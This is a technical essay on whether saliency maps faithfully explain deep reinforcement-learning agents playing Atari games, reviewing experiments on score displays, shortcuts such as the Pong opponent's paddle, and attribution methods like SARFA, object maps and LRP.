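Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid for the first time and must avoid five enemies. The game is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same positions. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One possible explanation is that the agent used the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route. They changed the display in four ways:

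- Reset: the score returned to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- Random: the score changed to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- Fixed: the score stayed at one number, chosen from 0 to 200, for the whole game.
- Falling: the score started at 3,000 and dropped by 1 to 20 points at every step.

They recorded reward and saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples. Reward over time changed under all four manipulations, usually because the agent died early, while saliency on the display followed almost the same course as in the original game. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. The paper's main figures use object maps, and the appendix to *Exploratory Not Explanatory* adds the other two types:

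| Change to the score | Object map | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Falling | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The gradient correlations are weak but consistently positive. Squaring them shows that the change in saliency accounts for 2 to 8% of the variation in the change in reward. The four p-values are all below 0.00001, as one would expect from 1,000 data points, one per time step. But neighbouring steps in a game are far from independent, so these p-values overstate the evidence. According to the paper's text, the object-map correlations were insignificant for all but one manipulation, but in its table only the fixed score has an insignificant correlation (p = 0.20).

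The correlations are harder to interpret because of how Atrey and colleagues handled early deaths. If an agent died before step 1,000, they kept its last reward for the remaining steps and set its saliency to zero. A manipulation that kills the agent early therefore lowers both reward and saliency relative to the original game. This could produce a positive correlation even if saliency during play were unrelated to reward.

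More basically, a faithful gradient need not change when the score does. In the driving example, moving the car from one side to the other reverses the agent's choice, but the gradient of the Q-value difference stays at 0.4. The gradient measures how sensitive that difference is to the car's position, while the position itself determines which way the agent steers. For the same reason, saliency on the Amidar score could stay steady while the agent's behaviour changes. Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency leaves behaviour underdetermined still holds, since the same map is compatible with many courses of play.

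The fall in reward also shows that changing the score display affected how the agent played, so the map did mark something that influenced the agent. But this doesn't show that the agent used the score to guide its play. Unfamiliar numbers may disturb the network, as flickering pixels anywhere else might. A suitable control would be to change an equally large area that the map leaves dark.

The fixed display removes all information about progress, so if the agent used the score to track it, fixing the score should have hurt play at least as much as scrambling it. Atrey and colleagues associate degraded play with the reset and random scores in particular, which fits somewhat better with the idea that altered scores disrupt the agent generally.

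### Near and distant enemies

People watching the Amidar maps also had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This suggests that the agent detects nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of each enemy over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away at each step. If the impression is right, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative. The ranges below cover the five enemies:

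| Map | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Perturbation | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for every enemy |

The object-map range excludes one printed value, −0.298, because it is inconsistent with its stated p-value of 0.35 for 1,000 frames. It is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which would match that p-value.

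The tables in Atrey and colleagues' paper show a weak correlation in ordinary play, although the paper describes these results as showing none. For the gradient maps, all five correlations have the expected sign, and four have p-values below 0.05. So the observers may have noticed something real, but distance accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in gradient saliency, which is much too little to support the explanation.

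The gradient results after the enemies moved are harder to use because the table gives a slope, a correlation and a p-value of exactly zero for every enemy. An ordinary regression with a slope of zero doesn't have a p-value of zero, so these entries probably come from a failed calculation or a constant input. Atrey and colleagues take them to suggest that distance has no effect on gradient saliency. The object maps are better evidence for this, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.97 after the enemies moved.

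Moving an enemy for one frame also creates an unnatural input. Tosch and colleagues explain that Amidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable of positions, so an enemy that an experimenter moves will jump back at the next step. Unless the experimenter also redraws the older frames in the network's input, the enemy appears to leap across the board. That sequence is impossible in the game and never appeared in training, even if each frame is legitimate on its own.

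Such an agent may also not need to know how far away its enemies are. Tosch and colleagues tested an A2C agent on Amidar with different rules for the enemies' movement, including random turns and active pursuit. In one test, the enemies started close to the player and the agent couldn't use the jump button, which lets the player get past them. The agent died quickly under every rule except the fixed movement pattern it had trained on. They concluded that their agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. A map on which saliency hardly changes with the enemies' distance could therefore be accurate for an agent like this.

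### From A2C to Q-networks

Atrey and colleagues chose A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and call the choice arbitrary because they were mainly proposing a method. The argument about state interventions applies to any agent that plays from images. So does the point about location, since the standard Q-network has the same convolutional layers followed by position-specific weights.

The Amidar correlations are much less transferable to Q-networks. Atrey and colleagues describe their gradient maps as derivatives of the output logits, so a bright score could come from a term that all the actions share and that has no effect on the actor's choices. In a Q-network, it could instead reflect the forecast of reward. The agents also respond differently to small changes. An actor that samples from its probabilities will choose each action slightly more or less often, while a greedy agent behaves exactly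 as before until another action's Q-value becomes the highest.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) provide direct evidence about Q-networks in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained dueling Q-networks on another rewritten version of Amidar and changed the game before play began. They removed enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line to the grid, marked up to four line segments as already travelled, or started the player somewhere else.

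In one example, marking a single segment as travelled cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it closer to finishing the level. With marked segments or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment. These versions of the game weren't much harder, since agents trained from the start with marked segments earned 77% of what the baseline agent earned in the ordinary game, and those trained with the new starting position earned 90%.

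The results of Witty and colleagues, who made no saliency maps, give two reasons for caution in repeating the Atrey experiments with a Q-network. First, general explanations of what the agent has learned are likely to fail in the altered game because the agent no longer plays competently there. Second, the network's predictions of state value become unreliable. Their errors were small and roughly balanced in the ordinary game, but in the altered games the network overestimated the value. A gradient map of an altered frame may therefore describe an inaccurate prediction.

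Witty and colleagues call such states unreachable because the game can draw them but no sequence of moves from the normal start leads to them. A state intervention avoids impossible pictures, but it doesn't make the picture familiar to the agent. Their results suggest that random actions in training are a partial remedy, since an agent that took 50 of them at the start of each training game earned almost twice as much reward as the baseline agent in the altered games.

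### Is the map wrong, or the explanation?

To separate these possibilities in a Q-network, an experimenter can choose an object, record whether the map of the greedy action's Q-value marks it, and then change the object through the game state. The Q-values and the greedy action after the change help to show where the error lies:

| Does the map mark the object? | Does that Q-value change? | Does the greedy action change? | Likely interpretation |
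|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The object affects the choice, though the map doesn't show how |
| Yes | Yes | No | The object affects the forecast, but this change doesn't alter the choice |
| Yes | No | No | The output is sensitive to tiny changes, but not to this one |
| No | Yes | Yes | The map missed an object that the agent uses |
| No | No | Yes | The object affects the Q-value of another action |

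The map fails only when it misses an object that affects the Q-value, or when someone uses it to predict an effect of a large change and that effect doesn't occur. In the other cases, the map can correctly describe one output while people draw the wrong conclusion from it. The experimenter needs to try several changes in many frames, because an object that doesn't affect the choice in one position may affect it in another.

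In Pong, a map can suggest a convincing but mistaken explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding by Delfosse and colleagues about PPO agents that use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. This works because the paddle moves up and down with the ball, and the agents play worse when an experimenter hides the opponent or changes how it moves. A viewer would naturally conclude that the agents follow all the relevant objects, because the maps mark the ball and both paddles, and nothing in them distinguishes this shortcut from ordinary attention to an opponent.

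Blüml and colleagues' own experiments use HackAtari, which changes the state of the original games by overwriting the console's memory. The first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations of 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. One variation freezes the opponent's paddle in Pong while the ball travels towards the agent. Others stop the cars in Freeway or shift the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels.

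Blüml and colleagues tested agents on variations of 17 games, and every type of agent scored lower overall, including the standard DQN and two later Q-learning methods. They also studied 128 people and report that, unlike the agents, people cope well with simplified games. These experiments didn't evaluate saliency maps, but they show that Q-networks could realistically be relying on shortcuts, so an explanation that assumes an agent plays like a human needs to be tested separately.

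When the game state isn't accessible, a generative model can produce the altered image. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) looks for a minimal change to an Atari image that makes the agent choose another action. In one Space Invaders example, the change removes an enemy. This directly addresses the agent's choice, but the image may show a state that is impossible in the game, because the game's program didn't produce it. One of the paper's two user studies therefore tested whether people could tell generated images from real ones.

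Untested interpretation has remained common. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that studies typically map a single agent in a few states and interpret the results by eye. Maier and colleagues cite the Breakout experiment in arguing that saliency research on game-playing agents still lacks a known mechanism against which to check explanations. Their differentiable Atari console could bring gradient maps closer to state interventions. If *m* is a value in the console's memory, such as an enemy's position, the chain rule gives

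∂Q/∂m = Σᵢ (∂Q/∂sᵢ)(∂sᵢ/∂m).

This adds up the signed effects of all the pixels that change when the enemy moves. As with the joystick in Space Invaders, the second derivative in each product has to come from a smooth approximation. An experimenter would still need to move the enemy by whole pixels and recompute the Q-values to find out whether the agent would choose differently.

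## When a map marks a region that looks irrelevant, is the map wrong or is the agent using it?

Saliency maps of game-playing agents sometimes mark things that a human player would ignore. Greydanus and colleagues trained an Enduro agent whose map highlighted distant mountains rather than a nearby car that it needed to avoid. They presumed that the agent was using the mountains to navigate. They may be right, but a map can mark scenery for other reasons, and changing the scenery would help to identify the cause.

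### Four explanations

Each of these explanations predicts a different result when an experimenter alters the marked region:

- The agent uses the region as a shortcut. Altering it should change the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, so the greedy action should often change. The agent should earn less once the region stops predicting what it predicted in training.
- The region informs the state value but not the choice. Altering it should raise or lower all the Q-values together, leaving the greedy action and the agent's return much as they were.
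- The mark is an artefact of the gradient. Any change that the game could produce should hardly affect the Q-values.
- The viewer has misjudged what is relevant. Altering the region should change the agent's actions, just as with a shortcut, but any other player who couldn't see the region should also do worse.

More than one of these can be true of the same region. The driving game shows why a raw gradient map can't separate them. Take three networks that all steer left when the score display reads x₁ = 1.5 and the car ahead is at x₂ = 0.1. The forecast network is the one from the earlier example:

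Q(left) = 10x₁ + 0.2x₂
Q(right) = 10x₁ − 0.2x₂.

The shortcut network also uses the score to steer:

Q(left) = 10x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1(1.5 − x₁)
Q(right) = 10x₁ − 0.2x₂ − 0.1(1.5 − x₁).

The ripple network practically ignores the score, but one of its outputs has a tiny, steep ripple:

Q(left) = 15 + 0.2x₂ + 0.001 sin(10,000(x₁ − 1.5))
Q(right) = 15 − 0.2x₂.

The table gives the gradients for each network and the effect of changing the score from 1.5 to 1.8:

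| Network | Map of Q(left): score, car | Map of Q(left) − Q(right): score, car | Change in Q(left) | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10, 0.2 | 0, 0.4 | +3 | Left |
| Shortcut | 9.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 | +2.97 | Right |
| Ripple | 10, 0.2 | 10, 0.4 | at most 0.001 either way | Left |

The raw maps are almost identical. The map of the Q-value difference correctly leaves the score unmarked for the forecast network. But it marks the score fifty times as strongly for the ripple network as for the shortcut network, even though the ripple network never acts on the score and the shortcut network turns right once the score passes 1.7. We can tell these two networks apart only by changing the score and checking whether the action changes.

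Measurements on the network can't show whether the viewer has misjudged the game. Suppose the left lane closes whenever the score passes 1.7. The shortcut network would have the same maps and respond in the same way, but it would now be right to use the score. To tell whether the agent learned a shortcut or the viewer misjudged the game, one has to find out whether the game's rules connect the score to the right action or the two were only correlated in training.

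### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues built a case in which they knew how a region that looks irrelevant could help the agent. They added a row of hint pixels to the top of every Atari frame, where a bright pixel marked a strong expert agent's most probable action. They trained "overfit" agents to imitate the expert from these frames. They trained control agents the same way, but gave the hint pixels random values.

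Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level on average. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, where the overfit agents' maps marked the hints. The control agents are important because a method that marked any isolated bright pixel would have marked their hints too.

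The researchers also showed videos of one overfit and one control agent playing Breakout to 31 students, first without saliency and then with it. Asked which agent had the more robust strategy, the students answered:

| Answer | Without saliency | With saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After seeing the saliency maps, 18 of the 31 students identified the more robust agent, up from 11 before. The other 13 still didn't, even though the overfit agent's shortcut was blatant. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said that agent mainly used the ball to make decisions, and afterwards the same share said it mainly used the hint pixels. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second look at the agents may account for some of the improvement.

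The experiment with overfit agents is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a strong shortcut, but it is not evidence about gradient maps. Greydanus and colleagues used their blurring method on these agents and report no gradient maps of them. They had developed the method because gradient maps looked poor to them, and their paper shows the two kinds of map side by side for an actor-critic agent. In an earlier workshop version, they add that gradient maps were difficult to interpret over whole games. They argue that following the gradient tends to produce unrealistic images, whereas a blur is a change that a person can understand. Gradient maps of the overfit agents might well have marked the hints, since a slight change to a hint pixel would probably affect the output, but we can't infer this from the experiment.

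The experiment also leaves out the state value, because the agents learned by imitation and didn't have to predict reward. A version for Q-networks could put two patches on the screen, one showing the expert's action and the other showing the expert's state value. A map of the Q-value difference should mark only the action patch, while a raw map of the greedy action's Q-value should mark both.

### A source tag, a pinball table and a tunnel

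In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a shortcut in a photograph data set that nobody had planted there. They examined an older kind of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, that recognised horses about as well as its competitors. For some horse pictures, its map marked the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the data set had such a tag.

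To test whether the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers cut it out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the classifier's decision. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. A neural network trained for the same task hardly responded when they removed the tag. The first classifier resembled Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

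Their maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which differs from the gradient. LRP starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer. The pixel scores add up to the output itself, whereas a gradient describes how the output varies nearby. For a Q-network, this means that an LRP map of a single Q-value divides up the whole forecast of reward, including the part that all the actions share.

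Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to networks trained with Q-learning. In Pinball, the maps came to highlight a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, which look like the most important things on the table. This matched how the agent played. It moved the ball to a switch by nudging the table, then kept nudging so that the ball passed back and forth over the switch and scored indefinitely. Nudging earns points this way in the Atari version, though a real pinball machine would soon end the turn. A viewer who dismissed the map for leaving out the flippers would have misjudged what mattered.

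The Breakout result is harder to interpret. The study measured the relative relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel over six training runs, dividing the average relevance of each object's pixels by the average over the whole frame. The ball became prominent early in training, then the paddle, and finally the corners where the agent digs tunnels. The study interprets this sequence as the agent developing a strategy. Averaging over six runs is more convincing than showing a few chosen frames, but a tunnel also makes a high score likely whatever the agent does next. Increasing relevance in the corners could therefore reflect a better forecast of reward, as it did in the critic's map of Greydanus's Breakout agent. Moving the tunnel and counting how often the agent's action changes would show whether the tunnel also affects the choice.

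People can also overlook a shortcut that the maps mark. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through maps for all 20 classes of photograph without noticing that their neural network used the padding around the edge of aeroplane pictures. They found this with the help of a program that groups similar maps, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

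The best-tested shortcut in an Atari agent involves the opponent's paddle in Pong, an object that looks relevant. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had an agent play randomly for 100,000 frames and found that the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated.

Researchers found that Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. They trained a different kind of agent, which gets a list of objects instead of pixels and computes relations such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and a decision tree then replaces the network. A path through the tree showed that the agent was comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. The researchers suggest that the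 opponent's paddle was a more reliable cue because the ball's image flickered.

They then tested agents that play from pixels. Importance maps of both PPO and DQN agents marked the ball and both paddles. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the PPO agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, and the DQN agents' scores dropped similarly.

Blüml and colleagues give scores for their frozen-paddle variation, which keeps the opponent visible. A Pong score is the number of points won minus the number lost, and runs from −21 to 21:

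| Agent | Original game | Opponent frozen while the ball approaches |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The first four agents use forms of Q-learning. Each score summarises 30 games, ten for each of three random seeds. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent with a different network design, had a lower starting score, but it fell little, so training on Pong doesn't always produce the dependence.

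The frozen paddle is an easier opponent, and people who had practised on the original game scored higher against it. Delfosse and colleagues also showed that a player doesn't need to see the opponent. They removed the opponent from the object-based agent's list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. This rules out the possibility that viewers had underestimated how much a player needs to watch the other paddle.

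Unfamiliar screens might still explain part of the collapse, because the agent never trained against an opponent that stands still as the ball approaches. The decision tree offers a specific explanation, but for a different kind of agent. A better test for a Q-network would place the opponent's paddle at several heights while keeping the ball's path the same. If the agent follows the opponent, its own paddle should move towards those heights, a pattern we wouldn't expect if unfamiliar screens were merely disrupting its play.

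The earlier *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that Pong agents trained against an opponent that always follows the ball use its paddle as an extra sign of where the ball is. In a custom version of Pong, it compared this opponent with one that moved up or down at random whenever the ball was heading for the agent. After 10,000 rounds of training, the agent couldn't score more than 15 points against the random opponent, although one would expect that opponent to be easier to beat.

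Delfosse and colleagues take their result as a reason to doubt that importance maps are faithful and detailed enough. They are right about detail, since the maps couldn't show that the agents got the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The case against faithfulness is weaker, because the maps marked that paddle and hiding it ruined the agents' play. The maps also marked the ball, which wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the ball may have affected when the agents moved or their forecast of the next point.

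A missing mark can also mislead. Greydanus and colleagues describe a Pong agent whose map marked little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that worked against this opponent. But the agent had a memory, and the method blurred only the newest frame, so the agent could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames.

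Blüml and colleagues also tested scenery like the Enduro mountains by removing the mountains from the shooting game StarGunner. i-DQN's score fell from 55,411 to 9,726, while standard DQN's fell only from 59,269 to 50,838 and IMPALA's hardly changed. So one agent can depend heavily on background scenery that barely affects another agent playing the same game, and testing one agent doesn't settle what a marked region means for the other.

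### A console whose mechanism is known

Researchers could judge explanations more easily if they knew how the system worked. Maier and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. They found patterns that looked meaningful but didn't correspond to how the chip was organised. The Atari console that Maier and colleagues rebuilt contains a version of the same chip.

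They wrote their differentiable console twice, in different programming languages, and compared both versions with the emulator released alongside the original DQN work. On all 64 games they tested, every byte of memory and every pixel matched on every frame. To get gradients, they pair each hard yes-or-no step with a smooth substitute:

output = soft + stop(hard − soft).

The term stop(…) keeps its ordinary value on the forward pass, so the output equals the hard result exactly. Its derivative counts as zero on the backward pass, so only the derivative of the smooth version remains.

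This lets us check some attributions. In Space Invaders, the joystick is known to move the cannon, so the plain gradient of zero was a false negative and the smooth version correctly marked only the cannon. Tracing the cannon's movement back to the joystick with the smooth version gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down, which is also correct.

The gradients still depend on the experimenter's choices. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the smooth version spreads an object over neighbouring positions, and so how far the gradient reaches. The known wiring shows whether a gradient falls on the right object with the right sign, but it doesn't determine how large the gradient should be.

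Knowing the console's mechanism isn't enough to explain a trained agent, which turns pixels into Q-values through its own learned weights. Take two Pong agents whose Q-value differences between moving up and moving down are

D = k(y_ball − y_own)

and

D = k(y_opponent − y_own),

where *y* is an object's height on the screen and *k* is a positive constant. While the opponent's paddle is level with the ball, the two agents make the same moves. The console's program shows that the opponent follows the ball, so it reveals that a shortcut is available. It can't reveal which agent takes it, because the difference is in the agents' weights.

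Tracing each agent's gradient back to the two objects' positions in memory could help tell the agents apart. Agents with planted hints would be a useful test, because the experimenter knows the environment's mechanism and can predict from the agents' training what they depend on.

### Testing a bright score display

Suppose a raw map of a Q-network marks the score display, as Wang's value map did in Enduro and Atrey's maps did in Amidar. The following procedure would help explain why.

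1. Save about 1,000 frame stacks from at least 50 games, covering early and late play. Draw a box around the score and another of the same size around a control region that the map leaves dark.
2. For each stack, compute the gradient of the greedy action's Q-value and that of the Q-value difference between the greedy action and an alternative with a clearly different effect. Moving left is a poor alternative to moving left while firing. Find the average saliency inside the box and divide it by the average over the whole screen. This is the relative measure that Lapuschkin and colleagues used in Breakout, and it allows a comparison between maps with different scales.
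3. Replace the score in all four frames with digits copied from real games. Use some scores that the agent could have had at that point and some from other stages of play. Changing only the picture avoids triggering rules that depend on the stored score, such as extra lives. As a control, paste the same digits over the dark region instead.
4. Recompute all the Q-values. Record how much they moved together, how much their differences changed and how often the greedy action changed. For each changed action, calculate Q(s, old action) − Q(s, new action) on the original frame. This is the cost of the change by the network's own estimate.
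5. Let the agent play at least 30 whole games under each of several conditions: with the true display, with a frozen display and with a display recorded from another of its games. Calculate the return from the actual rewards. The recorded display counts up in a familiar way but says nothing reliable about the current game, so it removes the information with less disturbance to the picture than random numbers would cause. Play further games with the recorded digits over the control region.
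6. Repeat everything with at least five agents trained from different random seeds.

The loss in Q-value in step 4 matters because the best actions often have similar Q-values. If 200 of the 1,000 actions change but the average loss is 0.001, the score mostly affects which of several actions with nearly equal Q-values the agent takes. If 20 change with an average loss of 2, the score may affect whether the agent survives. The experimenter should also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole games instead of single frames.

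These patterns would support different conclusions:

| Score in the map of the Q-value difference | Q-values with a new score | Greedy action | Return with a recorded display | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | Move together | Rarely changes | Steady | The score informs the state value only |
| Bright | Move apart | Often changes, at a real cost | Falls | The agent uses the score to choose |
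| Bright | Hardly move | Rarely changes | Steady | The mark is a gradient artefact |
| Dim | Move apart | Often changes, at a real cost | Falls | The agent uses the score, but the gradient missed it |
| Bright | Move apart slightly | Often changes, at almost no cost | Steady | The score settles near-ties |
| Bright or dim | Move apart | Changes as often with digits in the control region | Falls as much with digits in the control region | Unfamiliar pixels disrupt the network |

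If the agent does use the score, the experimenter still has to decide whether the score is a shortcut or the viewer was wrong to think it irrelevant. Training new agents with the score display blacked out would help, much as removing the opponent did in Pong. If they earn as much reward as the original agents, a good player doesn't need the score, and the original agents were probably using it as a shortcut. If they consistently earn less, the display may provide information that the rest of the screen lacks, such as how close the next extra life is.

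Training agents from different seeds shows whether a result is specific to one agent or common to agents trained in the same way. If the score is bright in some agents' maps and dark in others', but replacing it affects none of them, the variation comes from the part of the gradient that Q-learning leaves undetermined. If only one agent depends on the score, we can't say that DQN learns to read the display in this game. Finding no dependence in five agents wouldn't rule out the shortcut either, because if 20% of agents learned it, five independently trained agents would all be free of it about a third of the time.

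## Can another kind of map, or another way of training, do better?

Altering a game and replaying it with several agents is slow, so a map that directly showed what affects the choice would save a lot of work. The raw gradient map can't do this, because it describes one Q-value instead of a comparison between actions and covers only tiny changes to the input. Perturbation and relevance methods keep the same network but compute a different map. Saliency-guided training changes the network so that its Q-values depend on the pixels its map marks.

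### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method designed to mark only what matters to the chosen action. In one of the paper's examples, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps a black rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it from the board lowers the value of every move, so a method that measures the change in one Q-value marks the queen. Removing a black pawn on c6 leaves the chosen move's value unchanged but raises the value of a different bishop move, so a method that pools the changes across all actions marks the pawn.

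To score a feature, the user removes or blurs it, which turns state *s* into *s′*. A softmax converts the Q-values for the two states into probabilities P(s, a) and P(s′, a), which the user then compares.

If â is the greedy action, the fall in its probability is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

An equal change to every Q-value gives Δp = 0. SARFA also measures how far the perturbation rearranges the other actions. Applying the softmax to all the actions except â gives a second set of probabilities, P_rem, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much these change:

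D_KL = Σ P_rem(s′, a) ln[P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)], summed over a ≠ â.

The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity term K:

K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)
S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The driving agent with three actions makes a good test. Its Q-values are 15.02 for left, 14.98 for right and 12 for braking. Setting each input to zero in turn gives these scores:

| Input set to zero | Δp | K | SARFA score | SARFA score if all Q-values were ten times larger |
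|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car ahead | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.18 |
| Car behind | 0.158 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

SARFA correctly ignores the score display, which dominated the raw gradient map. But it rates the car behind about 13 times as high as the car ahead, although the agent still steers left when the car behind disappears. K is meant to discount such features, but here it lowers the score only from 0.27 to 0.24. When Δp is much smaller than K, the harmonic mean is close to 2Δp, so K has little effect.

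The last column is more worrying, because multiplying every reward by ten reverses SARFA's ranking of the two cars. This change multiplies the Q-values by ten but changes none of the agent's choices. SARFA's score can also fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Puri and colleagues intend. This can happen when a feature counts against the chosen action, because removing the feature raises the action's probability and makes Δp negative.

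Their main evidence comes from chess. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, and showed each puzzle either plain or with a map of the move chosen by Stockfish, a chess program:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' formula | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

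SARFA's maps helped players, but the other two kinds apparently made them do worse than having no map. Puri and colleagues write that the maps in the last row were slightly better than none, which contradicts their table. Either way, the study measures whether a map helps people find a strong program's move. A map could do this by highlighting the pieces a good player would consider, even if the program's evaluation didn't depend on them.

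Three experts also marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA agreed with the majority better than the other two methods did. Its agreement, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was 0.92, and did not change when a random piece that the experts or SARFA had rated unimportant was removed. Combining Δp and K with a harmonic mean worked better than using either alone. Stockfish searches ahead through possible moves, so its values come from a very different process than a Q-network's single forward pass.

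Puri and colleagues show example pictures from the Atari games Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders in which SARFA marks more compact areas than the blurring method does. The agents are Greydanus and colleagues' actor-critics, so the pictures provide little evidence about Q-networks. Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on Q-networks, and SARFA's results depended heavily on how the test obscured the screen.

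Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing things can't show how important an empty square is and can produce illegal states, such as a Pong screen without a paddle. They also acknowledge that scoring features one at a time ignores how the features depend on each other.

### Removing whole objects

Li and colleagues' object maps are simpler. If s_o is the screen without object *o*, the object's score is

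w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a).

Removing an object is a large change, so this method can detect an effect where the network is saturated and the gradient is zero. The score also keeps its sign, unlike the brightness of a gradient map.

The size of *w* depends on how the programmer processed the rewards. DQN training usually clips every reward above 1 to 1, which makes large and small prizes hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues instead scaled the rewards by the largest one in the game so their agents could learn different values for different objects.

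The method needs a list of objects. Li and colleagues made template images by hand and chose five games whose objects are easy to distinguish. An object without a template can't appear on the map, so a list of only players, enemies and prizes would miss the mountains in StarGunner or a row of planted hint pixels. Object maps are therefore poorly suited to finding shortcuts that nobody suspects.

Painting over an object also has to leave a screen similar to those the network was trained on. Removing one ghost from Ms. Pac-Man comes much closer to this than removing Ms. Pac-Man herself. The experimenter has to remove the object from all four frames of the input, or it will seem to vanish mid-game. If two ghosts block the same corridor, removing either one alone may change nothing, so the experimenter also has to test pairs of objects, and 10 objects make 45 pairs.

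An object map of a single Q-value mixes the forecast with the choice, as a gradient map does. Correcting this costs nothing, because each forward pass returns the Q-values of all the actions. For a chosen action *a* and an alternative *b*, the object's effect on the preference is

[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] − [Q(s_o, a) − Q(s_o, b)].

In the driving example, with left as *a* and right as *b*, this gives 0 for the score, 0.04 for the car ahead and 0 for the car behind. Unlike SARFA's ranking, this one doesn't change if all the rewards are ten times larger. However, someone has to name the alternative action, and the quality of the result depends on the list of objects and the way of removing them.

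### Dividing up the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on Pinball and Breakout agents, involves no perturbation. Its basic rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and it becomes unstable when those contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, the unit's output is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 30 and −29.

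A common variant therefore treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ⁺ and zᵢⱼ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of unit *i*'s contribution to unit *j*, and α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the input that contributed 3 receives all the relevance and the other receives none.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, uses this setting for its Atari maps. The setting keeps the maps tidy but discards evidence that lowers an output. If a hidden unit responds to a ghost and its only effect is to lower the Q-values, the unit receives no relevance, and the map may not mark the ghost even though the agent is fleeing from it.

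At the first layer, the study divides relevance according to the squares of the filter's weights, regardless of the pixels' brightness. Black pixels can therefore receive relevance, which they never do with gradient times input. But each filter divides its relevance in the same way over every 8 by 8 patch, so fine detail within a patch of the map reflects the filter more than the screen.

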